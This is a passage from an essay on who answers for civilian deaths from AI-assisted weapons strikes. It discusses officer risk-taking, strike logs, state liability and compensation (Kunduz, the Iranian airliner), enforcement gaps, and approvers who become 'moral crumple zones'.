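The reply works better if officers answer for the risk they took, rather than for each death as though they had chosen it. An officer who sends a well-tested weapon to sea for an hour takes a small risk, while one who releases an untested weapon over a city for a day takes a very large one and deserves punishment even if, by luck, nobody dies. Holding officers responsible for risk is fair to them and gives commanders a reason to be careful. It only partly satisfies Sparrow, who wants someone to answer for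 the decision to accept a particular death, because the officer can explain why the weapon was there but not why it judged that a truck was worth sixty lives.

### What records could add

Machines can keep better records than people. At Kunduz, the prosecutor had to reconstruct the colonel's beliefs from interviews, radio traffic and video. A targeting system could store the forecast, the value assigned to the target, the permitted limit and the time of approval. *Warfare* also cites research in which up to 45 per cent of American soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

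A log could also help close the gap in knowledge. If it shows that an officer opened a file listing sixty expected deaths and approved the strike eight seconds later, the officer cannot easily claim ignorance. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposed that after every strike recommended by AI, units record the model used, its stated confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Units would pass these records to higher headquarters, so a fault found by one unit could put the others on notice.

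However, a log can record that a network valued a truck at sixty lives without recording why, as in the design of Kwik and colleagues. Logs also belong to the army under investigation, which may keep them secret, as the United States has done with its inquiry into the Minab school strike.

### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal group that submitted comments in Hanan's case, gives the example of a systemic failure or a lack of structures to ensure that forces obey the law. Fielding a badly tested weapon would be a good example of such a failure. The state would have to stop the violations and make reparation.

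Victims can rarely enforce this themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 18 November 2020* (2020) confirmed that relatives of those killed at Kunduz had no claim of their own under international law, because in principle only their home state may bring a claim against another state. The judges doubted that German law could exclude official liability for all military action abroad, but accepted the finding that the colonel had breached no duty. Germany had already paid 5,000 dollars for each of 91 people killed and 11 injured, a total of 510,000 dollars, without admitting liability.

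Claims between states can achieve more. The families of those killed on the Iranian airliner could not sue in American courts, but Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay them 61.8 million dollars, again without admitting liability. The settlement took eight years and required a government willing to press the claim. Afghanistan's government was poorly placed to do so in 2009 because it depended on the forces that had bombed its citizens.

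As a more regular remedy, Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposed making states liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted with criminal intent. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. The proposal draws on industrial accidents, where courts came to make companies pay for injuries that no employee had intended. A state that had to pay for its weapons' mistakes would have a reason to test them better.

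Somebody would still have to decide whether the harm was excessive, since a lawful strike is not a violation. A no-fault scheme would avoid this by paying for every civilian harmed by an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch objected to such a scheme because compensation does not condemn anyone and few governments would agree to take part. Both objections are fair, but most victims of human decisions now see nobody condemned and do not receive adequate compensation. Compensation alone would be an improvement on that, and a state could pay it while prosecutors pursued any individual at fault.

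### Whether enforcement is the larger problem

The case record supports those who think that enforcement matters more than attribution, because it includes situations where establishing who was responsible would not have led to a trial. Prosecutors know who commanded the missile strikes on Ukraine's power stations but cannot bring them to court. Neither the United States nor Iran had joined the ICC when their war began, so the court could not examine the Minab strike unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case. The Rome Statute does not list excessive incidental harm as a crime in civil wars.

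Attribution still matters because the two problems have different remedies. A later government can surrender a suspect or open an archive, but it cannot supply knowledge that a commander never had. Armies also punish people without a court. After an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015, US Central Command disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because they had not known it was a hospital. Such discipline depends on finding out who did what, and it may be the accountability that officers most often expect to face.

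### The approver who takes the blame

Discipline can also fall on the wrong person. Devitt warns that operators may become "moral crumple zones", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. An operator can absorb the blame for the failure of a whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt holds that people are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could have intervened, and were free to decide. She expects that after an incident the public will demand punishment, and that those who built and ordered the system will escape it.

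In a scenario from the article on The Cove, a commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's model at 2.47 in the morning. The recommendation is based on sixteen hours of surveillance by people the commander has never met. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to advise. By Devitt's conditions, this commander could hardly deserve full blame for a mistake, but the record would show that a person approved the strike. Always requiring human approval can therefore make accountability worse if the person who signs had no real chance to judge.

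Under the protections the article proposes, a second person would have to approve strikes above a set level of expected harm, and the legal officer would ask five questions, including whether evidence from outside the AI shows that the target is lawful. The article also reminds officers that they can say no.

That last piece of advice places a lot of responsibility on one tired officer. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armies often blame a few bad soldiers for civilian deaths that result from rules of engagement, procedures and choices of weapon. Senior officers usually decide how many recommendations each shift must handle, how long an approver has, and how many deaths the software will allow. An inquiry into a wrong approval should start with those decisions, because the people who made them had more time to think than the approver's ninety seconds.
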